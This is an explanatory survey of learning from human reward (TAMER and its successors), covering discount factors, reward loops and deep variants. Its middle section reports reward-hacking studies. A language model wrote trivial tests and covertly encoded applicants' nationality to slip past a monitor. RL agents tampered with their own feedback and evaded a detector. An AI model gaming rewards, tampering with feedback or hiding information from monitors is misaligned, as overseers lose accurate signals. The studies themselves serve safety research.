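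VI-TAMER can update every state because the task has only 30. In a large task, the planner has to focus its updates on some states, and many reinforcement learning methods focus on those close to the agent. Knox and Stone tested this approach with aVI-TAMER, which simulates sequences of up to 40 moves from the current square and updates the squares along the way. It chooses these sequences with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method that first succeeded in Go-playing programs.

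All the agents in this experiment used γ = 0.99. In the continuing task, Knox and Stone compared 22 trainers who used VI-TAMER with 19 who used aVI-TAMER. The median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal was 70 with VI-TAMER and 250 with aVI-TAMER (p < 0.0001). VI-TAMER agents were also much more likely to reach the goal ten times within 450 steps (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone think that praise keeps aVI-TAMER close to where it starts. All values begin at 0. When the trainer praises a few early moves, the values of nearby squares rise, while distant squares that the planner hasn't updated stay at 0. The agent therefore returns to familiar squares, and the planner updates them again. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the goal, because the agent never makes them.

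VI-TAMER avoids this because it also updates squares the robot hasn't visited. If a praised loop has a value of 10 and γ is 0.99, a square five moves away has a value of about 9.5 even with no reward of its own, since the robot could walk back. The robot gives up little value by exploring that square, so a small amount of punishment can drive it away from the loop. With aVI-TAMER, the same square may have a value of 0, and the trainer would have to punish the robot much more before it left. Maps of the values learned by both methods support this explanation, since squares far from the robot's experience often had no updates under aVI-TAMER.

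VI-TAMER also did more calculation than aVI-TAMER, making about 4,800 updates per move compared with a median of 589. Knox and Stone doubt that this difference explains the result, because four times as many updates would extend aVI-TAMER's exhaustive search by less than one move.

Starting all values high would encourage the agent to explore, but it would also make the agent try many moves the trainer had just discouraged, and she might think it wasn't listening. The reward model also changes constantly, so the planner would have to either restart repeatedly from high values, losing what it had calculated, or stop exploring after the first few changes. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone suggest starting the reward model near the average reward, which would be a milder form of optimism, but they did not test this.

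Making the task continuing helped much less with this planner. A third group of 18 people trained aVI-TAMER on the episodic version, and their results did not differ significantly from the continuing group's. Agents did seem more likely to relapse in the episodic version, where 7 of the 9 that completed a perfect run early in training later got worse, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing version (p = 0.0923).

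The 2014 article repeats the continuing test with the 19 stored Mountain Car models, using a learner that also updates the states it visits. The agent performed better in the continuing version than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. Values of γ above 0.9 still gave poor results. The best average was at γ = 0.7, about 8 steps per episode faster than at γ = 0, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.246).

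### Adding a pit to the grid

A trainer can avoid the positive circuits problem in the simple grid by punishing every move. The agent then reaches the goal as soon as possible because the punishment stops there. This works only if every terminal state is a goal. If the agent can also end the episode by falling into a pit, constant punishment sends it to the goal or the pit, whichever is closer.

Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal and compared both planners in episodic and continuing versions of the task, again with γ = 0.99. They recruited 80 people and analysed data from 59, with 14 to 16 in each group. VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best on all three measures: whether the robot reached the goal ten times, how many runs it finished and how soon it first reached the goal.

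Its advantage over VI-TAMER in the episodic version was clear on all three (p < 0.0001, p = 0.0022 and p = 0.0128). This is the best evidence that continuing tasks help a planner, because Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to the two versions at the same time. They had run their earlier episodic and continuing experiments with VI-TAMER at different times, so the trainers may also have differed. The comparison with aVI-TAMER in the continuing version was weaker, with only one of the three p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

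In the episodic version, more agents reached the goal ten times with aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, than with VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, improving the planner without changing the objective could make the robot worse at its task.

### How far trainers adapt

Trainers might learn to avoid positive circuits if they had enough time with an agent that plans, since they change their feedback in response to what they see. Thomaz and Breazeal's participants gave more signals per action over the first three quarters of training, and some said they realized their feedback was helping. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) also describes people teaching differently depending on whether the robot makes errors.

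The grid-world trainers adapted too. In the episodic experiment, every trainer at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, but most of those at γ = 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 said that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive circuit. To prevent one, a trainer has to make sure that no possible loop has a positive total reward, including loops she hasn't seen the robot try.

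These people had a short practice session and about four minutes of recorded training, so the experiment can't rule out that they would have succeeded after several hours. In the third set of experiments in Ho and colleagues' 2019 article, people taught real learning algorithms that responded to their feedback, some by maximizing reward and others by treating it as a signal of which action was correct. Across all their experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people had a strong bias towards using reward as a signal. This makes it risky to rely on trainers to adapt to an agent that maximizes return.

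It might help to instruct trainers to reward the robot only at the goal, or to punish each step back enough to cancel the praise for repeating the step forward. Knox and Stone let their trainers choose their own strategy, so their results describe what people do without such advice. They also warn that a different interface, task or set of instructions could change the results.

### Choosing γ

When a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, Knox and Stone recommend that the agent either be myopic or treat its task as continuing. They suggest a myopic agent for practical applications, because planning in large tasks usually has to focus on nearby states. For research, they recommend looking further ahead, where they expect the greatest future gains.

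A designer should therefore start with γ = 0 if the trainer can judge individual actions. The designer can reasonably try a high γ, such as 0.99, if the agent can predict the results of its actions, the planner can update all the relevant states, and the task can continue after the goal. The designer should also have a reason to accept the extra risk, such as routes that may become blocked or a trainer who can recognize success but not the moves that lead to it.

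If the task has to remain episodic, the trainer's feedback limits how high γ can go. Let g be the human reward for the final move into the goal and l the average reward per step in the best loop available just before it. The agent will enter the goal only if g is greater than l/(1 − γ), which means

γ < 1 − l/g

With g = 1 and l = 0.5, γ must be below 0.5. Raising g to 5 raises that limit to 0.9. The designer can estimate g and l from a reward model fitted to pilot data, but should set γ well below the limit because trainers may create new loops later. If g is not greater than l, even γ = 0 may not be enough, and the trainer needs to give clearer feedback near the goal.

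The length of a time step also matters when comparing γ with values from other systems. Knox and Stone mention a prosthetic arm controller that used γ = 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for about 13% of its full value. In the grid world, where a step lasts 800 milliseconds, the same γ leaves reward one second ahead at almost 99%. A designer should decide how many seconds of future reward the agent needs to consider, then calculate γ from the step length.

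## Which reward-seeking failures short-sightedness prevents

An agent that circles in front of the goal collects praise without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by behaving in a way the designer would not want. A discount factor of 0 prevents some reward hacks and has no effect on others, depending on how many steps they take.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

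### A robot that can turn the camera

Suppose a trainer watches a cleaning robot through a camera and rates two actions in a row. Sweeping earns +1. The robot can also turn the camera towards a clean corner. She has no opinion about that, so it earns 0, but the room now looks spotless and she gives +3 for whatever the robot does next. The two plans have these returns:

sweep twice: 1 + γ

turn the camera first: 0 + 3γ

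Turning the camera has the higher return when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 2.7 and sweeping twice is worth 1.9. At γ = 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards, 0 for turning the camera and 1 for sweeping, so it sweeps. It does this even if its reward model correctly predicts the +3, because that prediction is for the next state, which the robot doesn't consider when choosing its current action.

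A low γ is not a safe substitute for 0. If the later praise were worth 20, turning the camera would be the better plan at any γ above about 0.05.

However, if someone knocks the camera towards the clean corner, the myopic robot will collect its +3 and has no reason to turn the camera back. It will also turn the camera itself if that step earns enough reward, for instance because the trainer thinks the robot is improving her view and gives it +2. She could also lead it to turn the camera by punishing it for sweeping badly, because this makes it try actions she has not rated.

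The same test, whether the agent must value later reward, sorts the other failures. Only some of the answers come from experiments with TAMER's reward models:

| Failure | Must the agent value later reward? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the end of a task to keep collecting praise | Yes | Tested in the grid world and with stored Mountain Car models |
| Going back to a state where praise comes easily | Yes | Tested in the same experiments, as loops |
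| Spending a step on influencing the trainer or the signal | Yes | Inferred from the objective |
| Taking an action that only looks good | No | Inferred from the objective |
| Taking an action whose consequences the trainer misjudges | No | Inferred from the objective |
| Taking an action that the model overrates | No | Inferred from the selection rule |
| Repeating whatever came just before a praised result | No | Inferred from credit assignment |

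### The credit window can lengthen a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. A TAMER agent's time steps fit this definition, but its credit assigner spreads each reward signal over several of them. An earlier action can therefore receive credit for a later reward even though γ is 0.

Suppose the robot turns the camera and the trainer praises the spotless room two seconds later. The delay distribution that worked better in Bowling covers 0.2 to 4 seconds, so it gives turning the camera as much credit as the action she meant to praise. If praise often follows turning the camera, the model learns to predict praise for it, and the myopic robot then chooses it.

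A wide window makes the agent less short-sighted than γ = 0 suggests, which gives designers another reason to narrow the window when they can. This follows from the algorithm, but no experiment in the TAMER papers covered so far tested it.

### Short-sighted training of language models

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. An overseer estimates how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and the agent learns to take the action with the highest total of

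r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Without r_I, and with a human overseer, this is nearly TAMER's rule. But a TAMER agent never sees an environment reward, which MONA allows, and it picks actions with an explicit reward model. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues instead adjusted the model's own weights, treating every step as a separate episode. They cite Knox and Stone's 2012 paper on discounting human reward, but neither the 2008 nor the 2009 TAMER paper.

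The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem. The model could therefore earn a high return by writing correct tests that were trivial to pass.

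After about 500 training steps with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It received less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Both models received the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also affected how the model learned to write tests, so the experiment isolates the effect of the horizon, much as Knox and Stone did with their stored Mountain Car models.

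In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned +1 and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

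0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than this while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more critically when the applicant had the nationality linked to rejection. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

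These results come from tasks that Farquhar and colleagues built so that multi-step hacking would earn more reward. They also told the programming model that it was a "bad programmer", because it would otherwise have had little left to learn. In another environment, agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary reinforcement learning never converged on the collusion the researchers expected there, so they could not test whether MONA prevents it.

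Their third published environment is a small grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to cheat. A designer who knew the length of the shortest possible hack could set the horizon just below it, but in practice nobody knows it.

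An agent with no incentive for a multi-step hack may still carry one out, since a step that looks good now may happen to prepare for one. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top Go players at first took for a blunder.

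### Tampering that takes one step

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested agents closer to TAMER in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their "Approval" agents, for which they cite the 2008 and 2009 papers as the source, treat approval as reward and set γ to 0. But these agents used large neural networks and learned over roughly 100 million steps, and the approval came from a trained network rather than a person.

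The agents moved through a simulated 3D room and collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the feedback, so an agent could change its own feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The simulated approver rated actions by how well they served the apple task and ignored tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

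| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The approval agents tampered more often than this but much less than the standard agent. If their route to the apples took them past a block, they threw it, saw high feedback and then went back to collecting apples. Like the cleaning robot, they took an opportunity that was already there but did not spend a step creating one.

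Penalizing tampering did not stop the standard agent from doing it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering and ended the episode whenever the network detected it with high confidence. The agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" proposes separating the action the agent takes from the action the approver rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one and asks the approver to rate the other. Suppose a good action deserves approval of 1, a bad one deserves 0, and taking the bad one adds 10 to the feedback that follows. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for the good action and 10 for the bad one, so it learns the bad one. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the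 time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on both. The agent then receives an average of 6 for the good action and 5 for the bad one, so it still learns to prefer the good one.

In 100 runs of this example, the decoupled Q-learner favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, while the ordinary approval learner never did. Without the correction for how often it asked about each action, the Q-learner succeeded in only 15 runs, because it tended to ask about the bad action in the same periods when it was taking that action.

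The proof that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every action by the same amount. Decoupling also reduced tampering in the apple room, where Uesato and colleagues say this assumption does not hold. But decoupling could still fail if an action raised the feedback on itself more than the feedback on other actions. For example, if the cleaning robot could persuade the trainer that turning cameras is good, she would approve that action whenever the robot asked about it. A TAMER trainer would also find decoupled feedback harder to give, because she would have to judge moves she had not watched. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and did not test their method with people.

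A more attentive approver may be enough in some tasks. In a second task, Uesato and colleagues used an approver they had trained to avoid tampering. Both ordinary approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the difference to the approver, because agents on the same task tampered often when the approver ignored tampering.

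### Influencing the trainer

An agent can influence its trainer in the same way that it can influence a pair of blocks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It may therefore learn to make an action look better than it is, but it has no incentive to win the overseer's trust now to exploit it later.

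The same reasoning applies to TAMER, and it doesn't require assuming that the agent knows it has a trainer. If the cleaning robot turns to face the trainer and she presses "good" because she finds it charming, the regression raises the predicted reward for turning to face her. But if an action gets no reward itself and only makes her more generous for the rest of the day, its predicted reward stays the same, as long as her later signals fall outside the credit window.

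### When approval depends on results

A trainer who waits to see what an action leads to before rating it can bring back multi-step strategies. If she looks at the camera's next view before rating the action that turned it, she sees a spotless room and gives that action the +3. Turning the camera is now worth more than sweeping, so the robot does it even at γ = 0. Her rating already reflects the action's consequences, including those the robot produced by deceiving her.

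Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan task. To rate a summary, they gave it to a copy of the model that did not learn during training, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as approval. The summary writer was never rewarded for its own later actions, but it again learned to signal nationality through tone, because summaries that conveyed nationality to the copy earned more approval.

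They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happened afterward. In their ranking of ways to approve a step, the safest is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task herself and ask whether the step would help. Estimating how useful the step will be to the agent is less restrictive and still fairly safe. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task and calculates approval from the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

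TAMER's first premise, that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term impact, puts her on the safe side of this ranking. Real trainers don't always stay there, and in Bowling they tended to wait for the pins to fall. This did little harm because the trainers wanted the pins to fall and the agent could not fake it. But if a trainer judges a cleaning robot by the picture on a screen, the robot might be able to fake the picture.

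However, a trainer who rates moves without seeing their results will misjudge their consequences more often. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers simulated outcomes instead, so that they aren't fooled by answers that only sound agreeable. This addresses a single-step failure but risks encouraging multi-step ones. A TAMER designer faces the same choice when telling trainers how soon to respond. Early ratings are safer if the agent can alter what the trainer sees, while later ones are better if results are hard to predict but also hard to fake.

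### Overrated actions

Even if a careful trainer gives honest feedback, the reward model will overrate some actions. The agent always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so overrating an action makes the agent more likely to choose it.

Suppose one action deserves a rating of 1 and the model predicts this correctly. The other actions all deserve 0, but their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 10 worse actions, the chance that at least one has a prediction above 1 is about 6%. With 100, it is about 46%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but an agent with many options, such as fine gradations of a steering angle, is more likely to choose an action whose rating the model greatly overestimates.

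A myopic agent compares only the actions available now. A planner that looks ten moves ahead with four options each can choose among more than a million sequences, some of which will lead to states where the model was trained on no feedback and may be badly wrong. If the myopic agent takes an action that the model overrates, the trainer sees it next and can punish it. If the action only looks good to her, she will probably praise it instead, and more training will make the problem worse.

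### Ratings for which γ makes no difference

Some ratings give a short-sighted and a far-sighted agent the same behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study the optimal advantage of an action,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where V*(s) is the best return available from the state. The advantage measures how much return the agent loses by taking this action before acting optimally. For the grid robot three moves from its goal, the long-term values of stepping towards the goal, bumping into a wall and stepping away were −3, −4 and −5. The best is −3, so the advantages are 0, −1 and −2.

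The best action in every state has an advantage of 0. If an agent uses the advantage as its reward, no sequence of actions can earn more than 0 in total, and an agent that always takes the best action earns exactly 0. The future then adds nothing to the choice:

Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The highest immediate reward therefore marks an optimal action at any γ, and no loop has a positive total.

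TAMER's trainers also praise good actions, so their feedback differs from the advantage, which is never above 0. Suppose a trainer adds 2 to every advantage, giving the robot +2 for a step towards the goal and +1 for bumping into the wall. A myopic robot still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.9, however, the robot could earn a return of 10 by bumping into the wall forever, compared with about 5.4 for walking to the goal. Knox and colleagues show that a learned estimate of the advantage can cause the same problem. If its highest value in some state is not 0, using it as a reward can change the agent's behaviour, and how much harm this does depends on the loops in the task.

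Knox and colleagues study people who compare two short clips of behaviour, whereas TAMER's trainers rate actions as they happen. Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how far each clip departs from the best behaviour, in which case the function learned from these judgements approximates the advantage. They recommend choosing the action with the highest estimate, as TAMER does, and say that treating the function as a reward and planning with it wastes computation.

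Chatbot developers often fit a reward model to human preferences and then treat each reply as a separate task, which sets γ to 0 even though the conversation continues. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the model has learned a reward. But if it has learned the advantage, its score already accounts for the later turns.

### The dispute over myopic training

Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that an AI system could be built to take whatever action its overseer would approve of most. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines this as the action the human operator would consider best "upon reflection". TAMER uses the same rule with a much weaker standard of approval, since its trainer presses a key within a second or so and has no time to reflect. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later essay on Christiano's work, gives the intuition that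 such an agent would not lie to its supervisors because they would not want it to, but warns that this sounds much simpler than it is.

Critics object that approval moves the hard part of the problem to the overseer, who has to work out where each action leads when a capable agent should ideally do that for her. They add that anyone who could give perfect approval could also give perfect reward. The advantage result shows how to convert one into the other when the set of actions is small. Subtracting the approval of the best action in each state from the approval of every action in that state gives a reward that makes a far-sighted agent behave like the myopic one.

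Defenders of approval reply that real feedback contains errors, and that small errors do more damage when the agent is far-sighted. A reward for collecting berries gives a far-sighted agent a reason to acquire money or power if these lead to more berries, even though nobody rewarded either. If the agent instead seeks approval for each action, a small error is unlikely to favour a catastrophic action, because the overseer would have to approve of every step towards the catastrophe. This reply is persuasive when the overseer can recognize a dangerous step, but much weaker when the danger lies in a single action that she doesn't understand.

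Richard Ngo's 2020 essay against myopic training, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, raised a different problem. Training a large model on immediate approval does not ensure that the model will be short-sighted, because it may learn to pursue its own goals within a task. Many defenders of myopic training accept this and claim only that the training doesn't reward long-term scheming.

The objection has little force against the TAMER agents of 2008 and 2009, because their linear models cannot form a plan and a separate line of code selects the action. That code would still select the action if the model were a deep network that only predicts human reward. The objection applies more directly to systems like the language models in the MONA experiments, where the network that learns from approval also selects the actions.

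## Learning from images: Deep TAMER and its successors

Deep TAMER replaces TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network, so that a person can train an agent whose only input is images. It keeps TAMER's myopic rule for choosing actions. A deep network usually needs far more examples than one trainer can provide in 15 minutes, and most of what Warnell and colleagues added addresses this shortage.

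### Why a linear model fails on pixels

In Atari Bowling, the agent's state is the two latest frames in greyscale. Each frame has 160 × 160 pixels, so the state contains 51,200 numbers. The game has four actions (do nothing, up, down and bowl), so a linear model with a separate set of weights for each action would have 204,800 in total.

The bigger difficulty is that most of the screen never changes. Suppose 5,000 pixels have the value 1 on every screen, and 10 more have the value 1 wherever the ball is. The trainer praises "up" for one position of the ball, and the update raises the weights of all 5,010 bright pixels equally. On a screen with the ball somewhere else, 5,000 of those pixels are still bright, so the predicted reward for "up" rises 99.8% as much. The agent now presses "up" on almost every screen. If the trainer punishes "up" on the other screens, the predicted reward for "up"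 also falls on the screen where she praised it, so the model learns about the ball very slowly.

Some preferences are impossible for this model to learn, however much feedback the trainer gives. Suppose the ball can be on the left or the right in each frame. The model has weights a and b for left and right in the older frame, and c and d for left and right in the newer one. A ball moving right contributes a + d to the prediction, and a ball moving left contributes b + c. A ball that stays still contributes a + c or b + d. The two pairs have the same total:

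(a + d) + (b + c) = (a + c) + (b + d)

If the trainer likes an action whenever the ball is moving and dislikes it whenever the ball is still, no set of weights can rank both moving cases above both still ones.

Knox and Stone avoided these problems by choosing features by hand, such as the number of holes in a Tetris board. In Deep TAMER, a network computes the features from the image.

### Compressing the screen before training

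This network is an encoder that turns the 51,200 numbers into 100. It is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters across the whole image, which lets it detect a shape wherever it appears.

Warnell and colleagues trained the encoder before any person gave feedback. They collected screens from the game while an agent acted at random. They then trained the encoder together with a decoder, a mirror-image network that learns to rebuild each screen from the 100 numbers. Training this pair, called an autoencoder, reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt screens. Afterwards, the researchers discarded the decoder and froze the encoder, so the trainer's feedback could not change it.

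A second, much smaller network predicts human reward from the 100 numbers. It has two layers of 16 units and one output for each action. Counting a constant term for every unit, it has this many adjustable numbers:

| Part of the small network | Calculation | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---:|
| First layer | 100 × 16 + 16 | 1,616 |
| Second layer | 16 × 16 + 16 | 272 |
| Outputs for four actions | 16 × 4 + 4 | 68 |
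| Total | | 1,956 |

Freezing the encoder's 76,035 parameters leaves only about 2.5% of the model for the trainer's feedback to adjust. When she responds to an action, the program backpropagates the error only through that action's output. However, the actions share the two layers, so praise for "up" can still change the prediction for "down".

The encoder can lose something the trainer cares about. If the ball covers 10 of the 25,600 pixels in a frame, leaving it out hardly increases the reconstruction error. Feedback could not then teach the agent where to steer the ball, because the small network would have no information about its position. The agents' success in Bowling suggests that the encoder kept enough information, but a designer with a new task should reconstruct some frames and check that the important objects are still there.

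Random play also has to reach the situations the encoder will need to represent. It does in Bowling, where even a random player throws balls down the lane. In a game with several levels, a random player might never leave the first, so the encoder would have no examples of the others.

### Learning from each signal more than once

The original TAMER agent learns from each signal once and then discards it. Deep TAMER stores every signal in a feedback replay buffer, together with all the recent state-action pairs that could have earned it. In simplified notation, the training loop is:

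```
repeat at every time step:
    s = the two latest frames, encoded as 100 numbers
    a = the action with the highest predicted reward in s
    take action a and record when the step began and ended
    if the trainer has sent a new signal:
        pair it with every recent step that has non-zero credit
        add these pairs to the buffer
        update the model on these pairs
    every 10 steps, if the buffer is not empty:
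        draw several past signals with all their pairs
        update the model on these pairs
```

Each update uses the weighted loss for separate state-action pairs. The immediate update lets a new signal affect the agent's behaviour straight away, while the replayed updates keep the network learning when the trainer is silent. Warnell and colleagues use a replay buffer because human feedback is sparse, whereas other deep reinforcement learning methods use one mainly to stabilise training.

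Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so the agent makes about 4 updates from new signals in 100 steps, along with 10 from the buffer. Each signal applies to the 76 or so state-action pairs in its delay window.

A 15-minute session at about 20 steps a second has about 18,000 steps. At these rates, it produces 720 signals, 1,800 replayed updates and almost 55,000 stored pairs. Warnell and colleagues put the typical number of signals higher, on the order of 1,000. The stored pairs are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and many pairs share the same signal.

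The buffer has no size limit, and the program samples from it at random. This is a problem if the trainer raises her standards during a session. If she changes her mind about an action after 10 minutes, two thirds of the stored signals still reflect her old opinion at the end of the session. Since 10 of every 14 updates come from the buffer, nearly half of all updates at that point still use feedback from before the change.

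The program also has more time to draw early signals. With a steady rate of feedback, it replays a signal from the end of the first minute nearly seven times as often as one from the end of the tenth. A designer could drop old signals or draw recent ones more often, but the network might then forget how to handle situations the agent no longer visits.

### Training an agent to bowl

Scoring in Atari Bowling follows ten-pin bowling, but without extra balls after the tenth frame, so the maximum is 270. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points after days of training.

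Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games of Bowling, which introduced them to the game and measured their own skill. They then had 10 minutes to practise giving feedback and could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it for 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues repeated the procedure with nine trainers using the original TAMER algorithm, which had a linear model of the same pixels.

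After 7 minutes, the average Deep TAMER agent outscored the average trainer. By the end of the session, it had also outscored a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them, and the other three played about as well. This is possible because the trainer only has to recognize a good throw, not time one correctly again and again.

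The linear TAMER agent did not learn a useful policy. Two reinforcement learners also failed to learn one in the same 15 minutes: Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep network, and A3C, which ran 16 copies of the game in parallel. According to Warnell and colleagues, these methods fail at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the score provides little guidance. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for the game, a deep Q-learner that started from human demonstrations.

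### What these comparisons leave open

The two reinforcement learners had to discover from the score alone what every trainer already knew, so Deep TAMER's win over them shows that human feedback is valuable in Bowling, but not that Deep TAMER is the best way to use it. Only the comparison with linear TAMER used the same kind of human signal, and linear TAMER differed from Deep TAMER in four ways at once: it had a different loss and no encoder, hidden layers or replay buffer.

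Warnell and colleagues credit the deep reward model for the improvement, but they did not remove parts one at a time to see which mattered. One test would be to give a linear model the encoder's 100 output numbers and the replay buffer. If that agent learned to bowl, the pre-trained encoder would explain most of the improvement, and a designer could leave out the network on top. Warnell and colleagues chose settings such as the number of frames and the encoder's structure by intuition, because collecting enough human feedback for a search was hard.

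The 15 minutes don't include the time spent collecting random screens and training the encoder. Warnell and colleagues point out that their method, unlike one by Christiano and colleagues, needs no simulator while the person trains the agent, and that it runs on an ordinary laptop. But they did use a simulator to prepare the encoder. On a physical robot, random actions could be slow or dangerous, so a designer might have to collect the images another way.

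The claim about beating humans also depends on who played. Each trainer's score came from two games, probably too few to become good at the game. The professional tester is a harder standard, but the tester's score is still compared with an average over nine agents, whose scores rose and fell during training. Warnell and colleagues write that Deep TAMER "significantly outperformed" linear TAMER, but they report no significance test.

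"Deep TAMER" tests only one game, Bowling, which suits a myopic agent. Each throw depends on one or two decisions, and the trainer sees the result within seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would work from images of a maze, where the agent has to make dozens of good choices in a row.

### Choosing from a continuous range of actions

Deep TAMER's network needs one output per action, so it can't steer by an arbitrary angle. A designer could divide the range of angles into steps, but this approach quickly becomes impractical as actions involve more numbers. If an action consists of three numbers and each can take 100 values, the agent has to compare a million actions.

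Before Deep TAMER existed, Ngo Anh Vien and Wolfgang Ertel extended TAMER to continuous actions and combined it with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement learning combined with human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (2012). *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien, Ertel and Chung, 2013) calls the extension ACTAMER, short for actor-critic TAMER, and reports that people successfully trained agents in Mountain Car and in Cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole. Both tasks describe the state with a few numbers, so these results don't show that the method works with images.

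An actor-critic agent has two parts. In a TAMER version, the critic is the reward model Ĥ, and the actor is a function A(s) that outputs an action. The agent trains the critic on the trainer's signals and adjusts the actor to make

Ĥ(s, A(s))

as large as possible. For example, suppose that in some state the critic predicts a reward of 1 − (a − 0.3)² for a steering angle a, and the actor currently outputs 0. The prediction is 0.91 and increases as a increases. With a step size of 0.1, the actor moves to 0.06, where the prediction is about 0.94. Repeated steps bring it close to 0.3, the best angle, without the agent ever listing the alternatives.

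This is less direct than comparing all the actions. A key press can change the critic at once, but the actor may take several updates to catch up, so the trainer may think the agent has ignored her. If the predicted reward has two peaks, the actor can settle on the lower one. It can also move towards an angle whose reward the critic overestimates because the trainer has never commented on anything similar.

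### Adding environment reward in DQN-TAMER

When the trainer leaves, Deep TAMER has no new source of information. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from environment reward. The agent trains the two models separately and chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

The weights α_q and α_h both start at 1. The program multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so α_h falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 46,000. Human feedback therefore guides the agent's early exploration, and environment reward gradually replaces it. The method can't be used for tasks without a reward function, which TAMER was designed to handle.

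DQN-TAMER's main experiments involved no images. The agents moved through an 8 × 8 maze or drove a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, and their networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units. A program simulated the human trainer. It gave +1 if a move reduced the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns, and −1 otherwise, with random delays of up to two steps and some feedback missing. Using a program let Arakawa and colleagues average 30 runs under each condition, which would have been hard with human trainers.

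DQN-TAMER learned faster and performed better than the other methods. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving when the feedback ended after 30 episodes. Arakawa and colleagues also tested a DQN that added the human reward to the environment reward. It beat an ordinary DQN when feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed.

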